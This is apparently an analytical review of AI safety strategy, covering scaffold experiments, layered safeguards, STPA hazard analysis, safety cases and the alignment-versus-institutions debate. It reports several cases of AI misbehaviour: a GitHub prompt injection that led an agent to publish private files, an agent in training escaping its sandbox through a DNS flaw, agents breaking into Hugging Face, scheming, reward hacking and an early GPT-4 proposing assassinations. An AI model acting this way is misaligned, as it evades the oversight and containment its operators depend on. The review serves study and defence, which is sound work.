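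Three models each received 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. One scaffold was a plain chatbot. The other three told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. Two raters, who did not know which scaffold was used, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities, including how well it helped the user check the answer. A good response to a question about combining two medicines might state its assumption about the patient's kidneys and name a blood test that would check it.

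On the 12 questions that left out important details, the verification scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with or without it. Llama-4-Scout did best as a plain chatbot, averaging 1.25, and averaged 0.50 with the verification scaffold, but the differences among its four averages could be due to chance.

The scaffold helped Claude a great deal but did not help GPT-4o, which is the pattern expected of complements. If the results hold up, an engineer who tested the scaffold only on Claude would greatly overestimate its effect on GPT-4o. Testing the models only without the scaffold would also be misleading, because Claude and GPT-4o looked almost the same without it.

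The experiment is small, with 12 such questions for each model and scaffold, and Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a stress test. The result for GPT-4o is also a little puzzling. In an illustrative conversation outside the experiment, GPT-4o responds to the same kind of scaffold with a confidence level, a list of assumptions and ways to check its advice, so it seems able to follow the scaffold at least some of the time.

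A more basic limit is that this scaffold, like OpenAI's standing instructions, works only if the model follows it, whereas a sandbox works either way. The finding therefore applies best to controls that the model has to follow, such as written rules and reminders to ask for approval. These tend to complement alignment, because a better-aligned model follows them more faithfully. Controls that work even when the model doesn't comply are more likely to substitute for alignment. Many products use both kinds and call them all "guardrails", which makes this difference harder to see.

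### Layered safeguards in practice

Companies already combine the two kinds of protection. Bengio and colleagues describe a safer model as a first line of defence and safeguards outside it as a second. They report that developers and researchers increasingly deploy and study systems that surround a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors. Several companies also refer to defence in depth in their plans for managing serious risks.

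Some layers are more established than others. Almost all leading developers train their models against examples of attacks, but as of the February 2026 report, few had used tools for interpreting a model's internal workings, or mathematical proofs about its behaviour, in their products. Some layers are outside the AI industry. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, which could stop a would-be bioterrorist even if a model had given perfect instructions.

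In mid-2026, Casper and Mindermann added society's resilience to their agenda, which had covered risk assessment, development and control. They did so after growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse showed that prevention alone was insufficient. Bengio and colleagues call efforts to build such resilience uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not.

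Widespread use doesn't show that the layers work, let alone that they fail independently. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that attackers given ten tries could still get past models' safeguards against malicious instructions about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, which could look quite safe in a test that allowed only one try.

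The 2026 report finds little evidence about how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, partly because developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Outsiders usually lack the data to replace the invented values of f and h with measured ones.

Bengio and colleagues also expect defence in depth to be less effective against what they call systemic risks, such as widespread job losses or people's growing reliance on AI to think for them. These harms could come from millions of people using aligned models as intended. A filter would not flag any single answer, so this part of h could remain high even if every layer around the model worked.

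## How a combined programme would set requirements and gather evidence

A company that accepts the need for both alignment and wider sociotechnical safety work still has to decide what to require of the model, what to require of everything around it, and what evidence would be enough. System safety engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the parts, whereas AI developers usually start from the model and work outwards.

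### From losses to requirements

Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI company. If one adds the checking that continues once a system is running, the work goes in this order:

1. Name the losses, meaning any harm, damage or cost that the people affected would find unacceptable.
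2. Find the hazards, the states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
3. Turn each hazard around to get a constraint on the whole system.
4. Map which people, teams and programs control what, and ask how each of their commands could break a constraint. Someone might fail to give a command, give one that does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
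5. Work out what could cause each of these errors, and what each component must do to prevent them.
6. Watch the system in operation, and revise the analysis when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

The team identifies losses first so that it doesn't start from the failures it already knows how to measure. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover defines a loss as "anything a stakeholder would be pissed off about", which includes much that no test of a model would detect.

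Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to apply STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google judged that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging for such a small effort, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the pilot did not involve a model with goals of its own.

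AI developers commonly train a general model, train it further to behave better, and then add filters and rules for its use. Dobbe says competition and financial pressure encourage developers to keep patching software this way instead of redesigning the system. Safety rules can follow the same order. For example, OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires stricter safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Mylius found that developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but described no systematic way of finding hazards.

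A clear advantage of starting from capability is that a developer can measure how well a model finds security flaws without knowing who will use it. But a capability threshold would never have caught the feedback loop in predictive policing, because very simple software can produce it.

### A coding agent with access to private code

Mylius's example is an agent that helps researchers at an AI company. It can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows how far to trust it. The company could break the law or lose trade secrets, money, its reputation or its ability to operate. Mylius also lists lost research productivity, for instance if the agent stops being helpful, so the team can't solve the problem by simply blocking everything.

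Mylius identifies 18 hazards. One is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and the matching constraint is that it must not. Other hazards include opening unauthorised communication channels and planting backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. The table shows one way to divide three such constraints among the parts of the system.

| Constraint on the system | Required of the model | Required of permissions | Required of staff |
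|---|---|---|---|
| Private code must not reach outsiders | Ignore instructions hidden in files and web pages, and stop when a connection is refused | Block outside connections and public posts from any session that has read private code | Security staff rule on exceptions and look into blocked attempts |
| No backdoor may reach the product | Write no hidden weaknesses, and report any it finds | Let the agent propose changes, but not approve them or edit the tests | A developer who did not set the task reviews each change |
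| Agents must not use unauthorised channels | Leave no messages for other sessions | Give each session separate storage and wipe it afterwards | Someone on call has the authority to halt the agents |

The permissions have to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which hidden instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Programmers read private files and publish code every day, and only the combination was harmful. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling private data and the tools that can write to the outside world. Software that the agent cannot bypass would then block private data from reaching those tools.

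They tested the idea on a formal model of a calendar agent. In their example, such an agent moves a meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. Without rules, a program that searches for counterexamples quickly found private data leaking into emails. With the rules, it found no leak in any sequence of steps up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is much stronger evidence than a sample of good behaviour, but it applies only to the formal model and depends on correct labels.

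Nobody can check the requirements on the model in the same way, so the team has to sample its behaviour, which is less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested. Whether staff can meet their requirements depends on their workload. If agents propose 400 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people. With fewer reviewers, some changes will get only a glance. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to approving them. Dobbe argues that ordinary users should not be responsible for catching malfunctions, because they often lack the knowledge to notice them.

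The company's requirements for the model therefore depend on what share of backdoors its reviewers catch, which the company can check while the agent is in use. Mylius's design regularly tests the monitors and the human auditor by slipping in artificial attacks. If the auditor misses half of them, the company has to reduce the number of changes, hire more people or improve the model. The correction may have to start much earlier in the system's development. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) describes AI systems as a stack of ten layers, from hardware to governance, and argues that people must eventually fix some problems found near the top by changing lower layers, such as the training data.

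All this takes a lot of labour, and Mylius hopes that language models can do more of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found new hazards, such as a tampered system description steering the analysis. A company that used its own model to find that model's hazards would be relying on the model's alignment before deriving any requirement for it.

### Whether a general model can have requirements of its own

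Dobbe objects to the common order in principle, because safety goals make sense only for a whole system in use, and engineers have to derive the model's requirements from them. A developer that trains a model for general use also has little contact with the nurses or programmers who know what could go wrong.

Dobbe makes a similar complaint about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies follow the AI Act. In early 2025, separate working groups were drafting the technical and non-technical parts, and the draft was split the same way. Dobbe argues that safety often depends on how technical and non-technical factors interact. In the coding example, a technical group could list an approval prompt as a safeguard, and an organisational group could list a trained reviewer. Both groups could do their work well without checking how many prompts the reviewer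 would see in an hour.

A developer can reply that a general model has no single context. Its training ends before most of its uses exist, so a developer who waited for requirements from each use would have none while shaping the model's goals. Some requirements also seem to apply to almost every use. A model that helps with code, refunds or hospital records should not deceive the people who oversee it, because they can correct its errors only if its reports are true. An engineer analysing any of these systems would probably reach the same requirement.

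This is a good reply, but it depends more on context than it seems to. A refund agent that omits its failed attempts from a report may just be keeping the report short, but a coding agent that omits a blocked attempt to reach the internet has hidden what the security staff most need to know. "Do not deceive your overseers" applies in both cases, but only someone who knows the job can say what counts as deception and how often the system can tolerate it.

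The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, addresses a milder version of this problem. It allows a supplier to develop a part before knowing which car it will go into, provided that the supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and the carmaker later checks them. A model developer could likewise state that its tests assume someone reads the model's warnings within an hour, and a hospital where nobody does would know that the results don't apply to it. This would be harder for a model than for a brake sensor, since a general model has far more uses, but it would let developers begin work on the model while still taking context into account.

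### Checking each action in its context

Lu and Bengio propose a design that takes context into account when an agent acts. One part of the software gathers information about the agent's goals, limits and surroundings. Another part, the scaffold, makes plans and proposes actions. A third, the harness, controls the agent's tools, permissions and connections. Before an action with serious consequences, several independent checks assess its likely effects, whether anyone authorised it and whether it has the right target. The harness can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back to a safer option.

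Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals, would provide one of the checks. Suppose it gives a software patch a 95% chance of fixing a flaw and a 2% chance of interrupting an essential service. If the limit for interruptions is 1%, the harness would hold the patch back. The limit protects the service only if the prediction is accurate. If the system put the risk at 0.5% when it was really 5%, the harness would let the patch through.

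Lu and Bengio therefore require that training not reward the predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world, so it should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. The training data would record a company's claim that a product is safe as something the company said, not as a fact. A separate monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent would have less chance to notice or interfere with it.

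The system boundary can also move, so that an agent and its checks become one component of a larger system, such as a hospital, which then needs its own checks. Checking at each level fits Dobbe's demand for context better than a single certificate for the model would.

In this design, people set the goals, the limits on risk and the list of decisions that need human approval. The harness applies those limits in routine cases and passes difficult ones to a person. Lu and Bengio do not say whether the people who set the limits should work for the developer, the customer or a regulator, though these may want very different limits. They want organisations and countries to share evidence in a common form, because none of them sees enough near misses alone. They report no trial of the design.

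### A dispute about safety cases

Several industries present safety evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

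In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case with the design and update it until the system goes out of service. Alignment researchers have mostly written theirs for the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues say such a case amounts to calling a system safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

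They would include much earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data. They would also have managers consider the dangers of a new type of model, such as one whose reasoning would be harder to read, before anyone builds it.

The comparison with aircraft is fair as a criticism of late testing, but it may overstate how well AI developers can justify their design choices. An aircraft engineer can explain why a stronger wing makes a crash less likely. Developers understand much less about how a training choice affects a model's goals, so a record of careful decisions might show only that people took care. Feakins and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They call setting requirements for components one of the hardest problems for advanced AI, because the field lacks the established standards that other industries use to set theirs. The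 top-level goal in their sample case is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. That goal is not tied to a particular use, so even these critics start fairly close to the general model.

They are clearer than Lu and Bengio about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Regulators, users and developers need to settle how much risk to tolerate, and a named "risk owner" then accepts what remains or pays to reduce it further. British regulators expect the owner to keep reducing a risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The choice of owner matters a great deal. In one of their examples, a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer may accept the remaining risk, although much of the harm could fall on other people.

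### OpenAI's rules after the July incident

OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards these critics. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Developers would then have to argue for safety during training instead of waiting until release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

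OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Models train without internet access inside three layers of isolation, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever the researchers' programs are doing. The output also stops if the Control Room fails.

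A switch that works in 35 seconds cannot help until someone decides to use it, as an escape on September 20 shows. An agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company's rules call for a halt if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. If that rule already covered this job, staff missed the limit by about two hours. In STPA's terms, they gave the stop command too late.

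OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. System safety engineers ask for this sort of feedback, though here it came after the event.

Once staff start to use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and filters. The model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, much like the agent in Mylius's example. Before a model leaves isolation, the company tests whether it evades security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch whatever job it is doing, so being easy to monitor is close to a requirement in every context.

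The company itself decides whether the evidence is enough. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. The assessments give outsiders a better view of the evidence, but management still decides whether to go ahead.

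### Which kind of evidence sets the terms

OpenAI's stages combine both kinds of work, but the model's test results help determine how much freedom it gets. Dobbe would also test the model, but to help people find a way to use it in which its bad outputs do no harm, or to give them grounds to reconsider using it at all.

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to let it approve its own changes, and a new version of the model has written 100,000 test changes without a backdoor. A manager who starts from the model would see this as a strong reason to relax human review, since it was there to compensate for a model nobody could trust. A safety engineer who starts from the losses the company wants to prevent would first ask whether the company can accept any unreviewed change to its product. If it can't, the test result doesn't justify letting the agent approve its own changes. If it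 might, someone has to redo the analysis without the reviewers, who may also have been catching unintentional errors and badly chosen tasks.

The manager and the engineer would both pay for the alignment tests and the access controls. The manager would measure the model's behaviour and then decide how strict the controls need to be, while the engineer would start with the requirements for the whole system and use them to set how well the model has to behave.

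## Which work should come first if both are needed

People can agree that AI needs both aligned models and sound institutions and still disagree about what the next researcher should work on. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, and Steven Byrnes disagreed publicly about this in March 2025. Byrnes offered Casper something very close to the conciliatory reply that both are needed, so their exchange shows what happens when someone tries to settle the dispute that way.

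### The exchange between Casper and Byrnes

In the essay that started the exchange, Casper asked AI safety researchers to stop treating safety as a technical problem that somebody will one day solve. He wrote that alignment could be sufficient for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considered both conditions highly uncertain, and expected some of the leading developers to be malicious or reckless once powerful AI spreads.

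Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology. Reactors reliably make electricity and warheads reliably destroy cities, as their users want, so the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved. But people still live in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. Casper therefore wanted the AI safety community to put institutions first by building up governments' ability to regulate, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

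The comparison with nuclear weapons is good evidence that a technology can be under its owners' control and still be dangerous. It is a weaker guide to which work should come first, because it starts from a point where engineers have already solved the technical problem. A warhead also has no goals of its own and does not look for ways around its safety catch.

Byrnes replied that hardly anyone who works on alignment thinks it is sufficient, and that his colleagues discuss governance and competition all the time. He also argued that alignment is necessary because, without it, people will eventually have a very profitable recipe for ever more powerful AI systems that do not care whether humans live or die. He wrote that if Casper agreed both kinds of work were necessary, he should be cheering alignment researchers on while encouraging more people to work on everything else. Byrnes thought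 the two were obviously not competing, although the essay read as if they were.

Casper did not really agree that better alignment is necessary, because he thinks people are more likely than not good enough at it already. He pointed to a question in his essay about how likely it is that, if AI causes a catastrophe, the people who trigger it will have been following the best safety practices of the time. He thinks the chance is very small.

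Byrnes also thinks it is small, yet he expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. They can agree on the figure because it depends on how many developers are careful as well as on how well their precautions work. Suppose nine careless developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one careful developer has a 10% chance. The careful one accounts for only about 5% of the expected catastrophes. But a 10% chance is still far too high, so even the careful developer's precautions are not good enough.

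Byrnes added a comparison with biosafety. He wrote that a laboratory in Wuhan was still studying potential pandemic viruses at biosafety level 2, which he considers inadequate, but that this did not make it a waste of time to invent level 4, the strictest set of precautions. He wants one group of people to make those precautions cheap and easy to use, a second to press laboratories to adopt them, a third to argue against doing such research at all, and a fourth to work on stopping bioterrorists.

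Casper replied that he was glad strict precautions exist and had never said alignment solutions shouldn't exist. He had written the essay for the leading AI companies and their allies, who he thought focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. He also repeated the essay's point that progress in alignment speeds up AI and makes misuse more dangerous.

Byrnes said that Casper should have written two posts, one announcing the good news that alignment is easy and the other the bad news that institutions are not ready. Byrnes would have disagreed with the first and agreed with the second. So he and Casper already agreed that alignment is insufficient and that institutions need work. They still disagreed about how valuable further improvements in alignment would be and whether they might do harm.

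### How hard future models will be to align

Byrnes expects future AI to differ from present systems in a way that will make alignment much harder, whereas Casper's evidence comes mostly from systems already in use. In a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Casper discussed three recent failures: a version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let users turn photographs of real people into nude images. He said the companies could have prevented all three with what researchers knew by the end of 2023. For every catastrophe that careful people cause through an unforeseeable mistake, he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignore best practice or want to do harm.

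Some measurements also give reason for optimism. Petri, an automated auditor, tests a model in realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour, and a second model scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though xAI, which makes Grok, was "a different story". Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". But as Rinehart says, nobody can guarantee that the trend will continue in much more capable models. The scores also come from tests, which newer models are good at recognising.

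A month after Casper's interview, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident fits part of his account, since the sandbox lacked well-known protections and training had rewarded cheating, but another part fits less well because this was a leading company that had found an earlier breach and thought the problem was fixed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. A judgement from March 2025 that alignment was good enough may therefore not apply to the models of late 2026.

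People often sum up their worries about AI as the probability that it will cause human extinction or something comparable. Casper puts this at 5% to 10% and Shapira at around 50%. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists estimates from the leaders of five AI companies that range from about 0% to 25%. These numbers are a poor guide to priorities, partly because they can include misuse as well as misalignment. As Casper told Shapira, the starting figure matters less than how far people can lower it, and by what means.

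Believing that future models are likely to be misaligned is a reason to put alignment research first only if that research has a reasonable chance of working. Shapira, for example, is much more worried than Casper about misaligned superintelligence, but he thinks most current alignment research will be irrelevant to it and wants an international pause instead.

### Whether companies will do the work anyway

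Even if alignment research works, governments and charities have less reason to fund it if AI companies will do it for commercial reasons. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* claims that alignment research is likely to be key to staying competitive, but AE Studio works on alignment and so has an interest in making that claim. Companies' actions are better evidence. Anthropic, for example, has set AI agents to work on ten kinds of alignment failure. It reports that for deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

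In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) suggest distinguishing alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful from work that mainly reduces the risk of large-scale accidents and misuse. A single technique can do both, as when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves a model's summaries and also teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

Like Krueger, Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect the part of the work that reduces risk, though they did not try to measure how strong the incentives are. They recommend spending public money on work with a high ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, such as training models not to seek more power than a task needs, and building small misaligned models to study them. Not all of the paper's reviewers agreed with these examples, so even experts find the ratio hard to judge.

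Raemon, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, took this reasoning further in a 2026 discussion, arguing that companies will eventually work on problems that are easy to see and that hurt sales. If safety researchers solve those problems early, AI arrives sooner, the world gains no extra time to use the solution, and the researchers lose years they could have spent on problems that are harder to see. Another commenter objected that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to start fixing it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop and wait until the company succeeds.

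Companies have so far invested in alignment, and some scores have improved. But according to Casper, the companies behind ChatGPT and Grok failed to use precautions they already had. The *Shallow review* listed many safety teams at OpenAI in 2025 but no public alignment agenda. Someone who thinks the market rewards alignment therefore has a reason to leave the visible part of the work to companies, but not all of it.

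### One dangerous period or an unending task

Another reader of Casper's 2025 essay rejected its picture of an unending struggle. This reader expects a pivotal period of at most a few decades, after which much more intelligent successors will be in charge and smart enough to solve most of today's coordination problems. If so, technical work on the handover would have permanent effects, while much of the work on present institutions would soon be obsolete.

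Casper now calls himself "anti-timelines". He told Shapira that he expects the yearly chance of human extinction to reach a fairly low peak and then decline slowly, with no single decisive decade. He said that the 1960s were an especially dangerous time for nuclear war, but that surviving them did not make the world safe from nuclear weapons.

How the risk is spread over time affects priorities even when the total risk is the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 2% a year for ten years and nothing afterwards, for a total of about 18%. A chance of 0.2% a year for a century gives almost the same total. A measure that halves the yearly risk, but works only for the first ten years, would cut the total to about 10% in the first case and to about 17% in the second.

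An alignment method that stops working when companies adopt a new kind of model is a temporary measure, as is a law that the next government repeals. People who expect AI safety to be an unending task should therefore look for work that lasts, such as training officials who can understand each new generation of systems.

Someone who believes there will be one dangerous period need not put alignment first, because a pause might be a better way through it. Shapira thinks the more basic disagreement is about whether people would get a second chance. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to leave them no opportunity to correct their mistake. Casper thinks mistakes are easier to recover from, so people can learn from incidents, change the rules and hold companies liable. If Shapira is right, people must either solve alignment before building a superintelligence or not build one.

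### Present harms and later ones

Casper also addresses harms that are already happening, often citing the history of image generators. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could make realistic pictures, and it filtered the training data, blocked certain requests and banned abusive accounts. Casper has looked for evidence that any online community regularly used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of people without their consent, and has found none.

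Four months later another developer released Stable Diffusion, which was about as capable. Anyone could download it, and its training data included a lot of pornography. People have since built so many tools on models of this kind that making such images is now easy. Casper thinks OpenAI's precautions were excellent but did very little to make the world safer.

The example is strong evidence against relying on one careful developer. It is weaker evidence against alignment in particular, because OpenAI also used account bans and other controls outside the model, and those did not protect anyone from Stable Diffusion either. The example also concerns users who want to do harm. Developers who want to avoid accidents might adopt a published alignment method if it were inexpensive. Byrnes wants the strictest biosafety precautions to be inexpensive and easy to use for the same reason.

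Shapira objected that technology has so far brought far more benefit than harm. He worries about a break with the past, when human brains are no longer the most capable minds, and doubts that today's scandals show what it will be like. Casper answered that people whom technology has served badly rarely take part in these discussions. By one estimate he cited, only 16% of the world's people use generative AI, and 26% don't use the internet.

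This disagreement is partly about values. Someone who gives great weight to people suffering now has a reason to support enforcement against abusive images, whatever happens with superintelligence. The disagreement is also about whether present work prepares people for later dangers. Casper thinks it does, and compares it to fighting crime, which no society expects to finish. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of work. Rules on liability and incident reporting could apply to much more capable systems, but experience in removing images from websites may not help stop an agent that copies itself between computers.

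### Whether alignment work can do damage

Casper thinks that some alignment work makes the world more dangerous. He told Shapira he was fairly sure that, if he had a button to halt three lines of research, he would press it: automated alignment research; "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily judge; and "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than humans. He would keep research on removing dangerous abilities from models, which he does himself. At the time of the interview, he split his work about equally between technical safeguards and governance.

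The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more generally that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient model will help its user build an unsafe one. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings also help developers build the next model faster. A model that always tells the truth can answer questions about how to build something dangerous. Critch concludes that researchers need a "social model", an explicit account of how companies, governments and users will apply their results.

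Critch doesn't claim that alignment research is harmful on the whole, or that faster progress is always bad. He was pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to terms with what was happening. One reader replied that a researcher could reasonably work on obedience without a detailed social model. Such work is likely to help on balance if AI that pursues the wrong goals is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, which depends on how likely misalignment is.

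Guest and colleagues set out four ways in which alignment work could increase large-scale risks, and suggest remedies for each.

| Problem | How alignment work could add to the risk | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | It advances AI's abilities faster than it advances safeguards | Ask outside experts to challenge each project; share some findings only with people who build safeguards |
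| False sense of security | People overrate a model's safety, or assume that present methods will work on future models | Audits by outsiders; a way to withdraw or restrict a model after release |
| Dangerous valley | A model becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from, but not safe enough for everyone else | Licences that let regulators block a release; better protection against theft of models |
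| Bad principal | A developer or government with harmful aims gets a more obedient tool | Deny such groups large computing clusters; stop them from stripping the safeguards out of other developers' models |

Krueger calls the dangerous valley the "ditch of danger". Casper makes a similar point with the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people used them more. He finds it very plausible that safer AI leads to enough extra use to raise the total risk, but he doesn't measure how much use responds to safety.

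### The evidence for each kind of damage

There is good evidence that alignment work makes AI more useful, and therefore more profitable. *What just happened?* (2026), a history by former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train its InstructGPT models. Human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model more than 100 times larger that OpenAI had trained only to imitate good answers. Their preference may exaggerate the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please those raters.

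Ngo also recalls colleagues who worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, partly because they hoped looking things up would make it more honest. He says ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and drew many billions of dollars into AI when it launched. In a companion post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he warns that building automated alignment researchers is likely to repeat the mistake, because the work is so close to making AI more capable.

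It is much harder to show that the world became less safe as a result. Ngo is not confident that faster progress has been bad. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. Guest and colleagues suspect that accidental contributions to AI's abilities may be small, because so many people are trying to improve them on purpose.

Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight research at Anthropic, accepted much of Ngo's history but not its conclusion. Many of the faults that customers notice are alignment failures, so Marks thinks fixing them will almost inevitably speed up the AI business. Deciding whether the work was worth doing also requires counting its benefits, and Marks pointed out that AI could be much worse than it is. For example, models might not hold back from causing havoc, or might not write out their reasoning in words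 that people can monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck, and neither of them can observe what would have happened without the research.

As an example of misuse, Guest and colleagues mention an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible, before training it to be harmless. When a tester posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model proposed assassinating leaders of the field and named some. OpenAI never planned to release that version. This is clear evidence that making a model more obedient to its user can make it more dangerous. It also shows why the choice of principal matters, because further training towards what OpenAI wanted reduced the problem. Such training would not protect against a developer with bad intentions.

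The evidence for false assurance is more mixed. People can mistake apparent success for real success. When researchers used human ratings to train a robot hand to grasp objects, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. But Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 without aligning it better. Its strange behaviour alerted many people to the problem and did little damage, and the fixes available then might not have worked on later models.

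Casper adds that alignment research is ideal for "safety washing", because a company can point to it while it keeps building whatever it likes. This suspicion about incentives is reasonable, but showing harm would require finding a regulator or company that dropped a useful precaution because alignment research had reassured it.

Halting the research Casper objects to would reduce risk only if companies then held back systems they could not align. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought they would have to, since a company cannot sell a model it cannot align. But in Casper's own examples, ChatGPT and Grok reached the public with obvious faults even though, by his account, the remedies were years old. If companies would release unaligned systems anyway, halting alignment research without halting development would leave people with more dangerous systems. Casper also wants development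 to slow to perhaps a tenth of its present speed, and his proposal makes much more sense combined with that slowdown.

Guest and colleagues expect that people can reduce all four problems enough for alignment work to remain highly beneficial. Most of their remedies are institutional, such as audits, licences and control over computing power, so the value of alignment work depends partly on whether governments adopt them. In the meantime, Guest and colleagues advise funders to ask how much each project would reduce accidents and misuse, how it might increase them, and whether anyone can prevent the increase.

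## How money has been divided between the two

Funders decide how much to spend on alignment and on outside controls based on their beliefs about each. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has run a separate programme for each.

### Two programmes at one institute

In May 2024 the UK government promised up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, used the term for research on the broader risks that AI poses to society, beyond the capabilities of individual models. The first phase provided £4 million, and the government said in *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that the rest would follow in later phases.

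The institute announced the 20 winners in *Strengthening AI resilience*. One team is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Another, from the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a partner, is studying AI in high-hazard workplaces. Both tasks are familiar in system safety engineering. The institute gave no total for the awards, but 20 grants of up to £200,000 come to at most £4 million. Its *Grants* page lists the scheme as closed and mentions no second phase. The other £4.5 million may have gone unspent or funded related work under another name. For example, the institute's Challenge Fund offered grants of the same size for research on misuse and safeguards.

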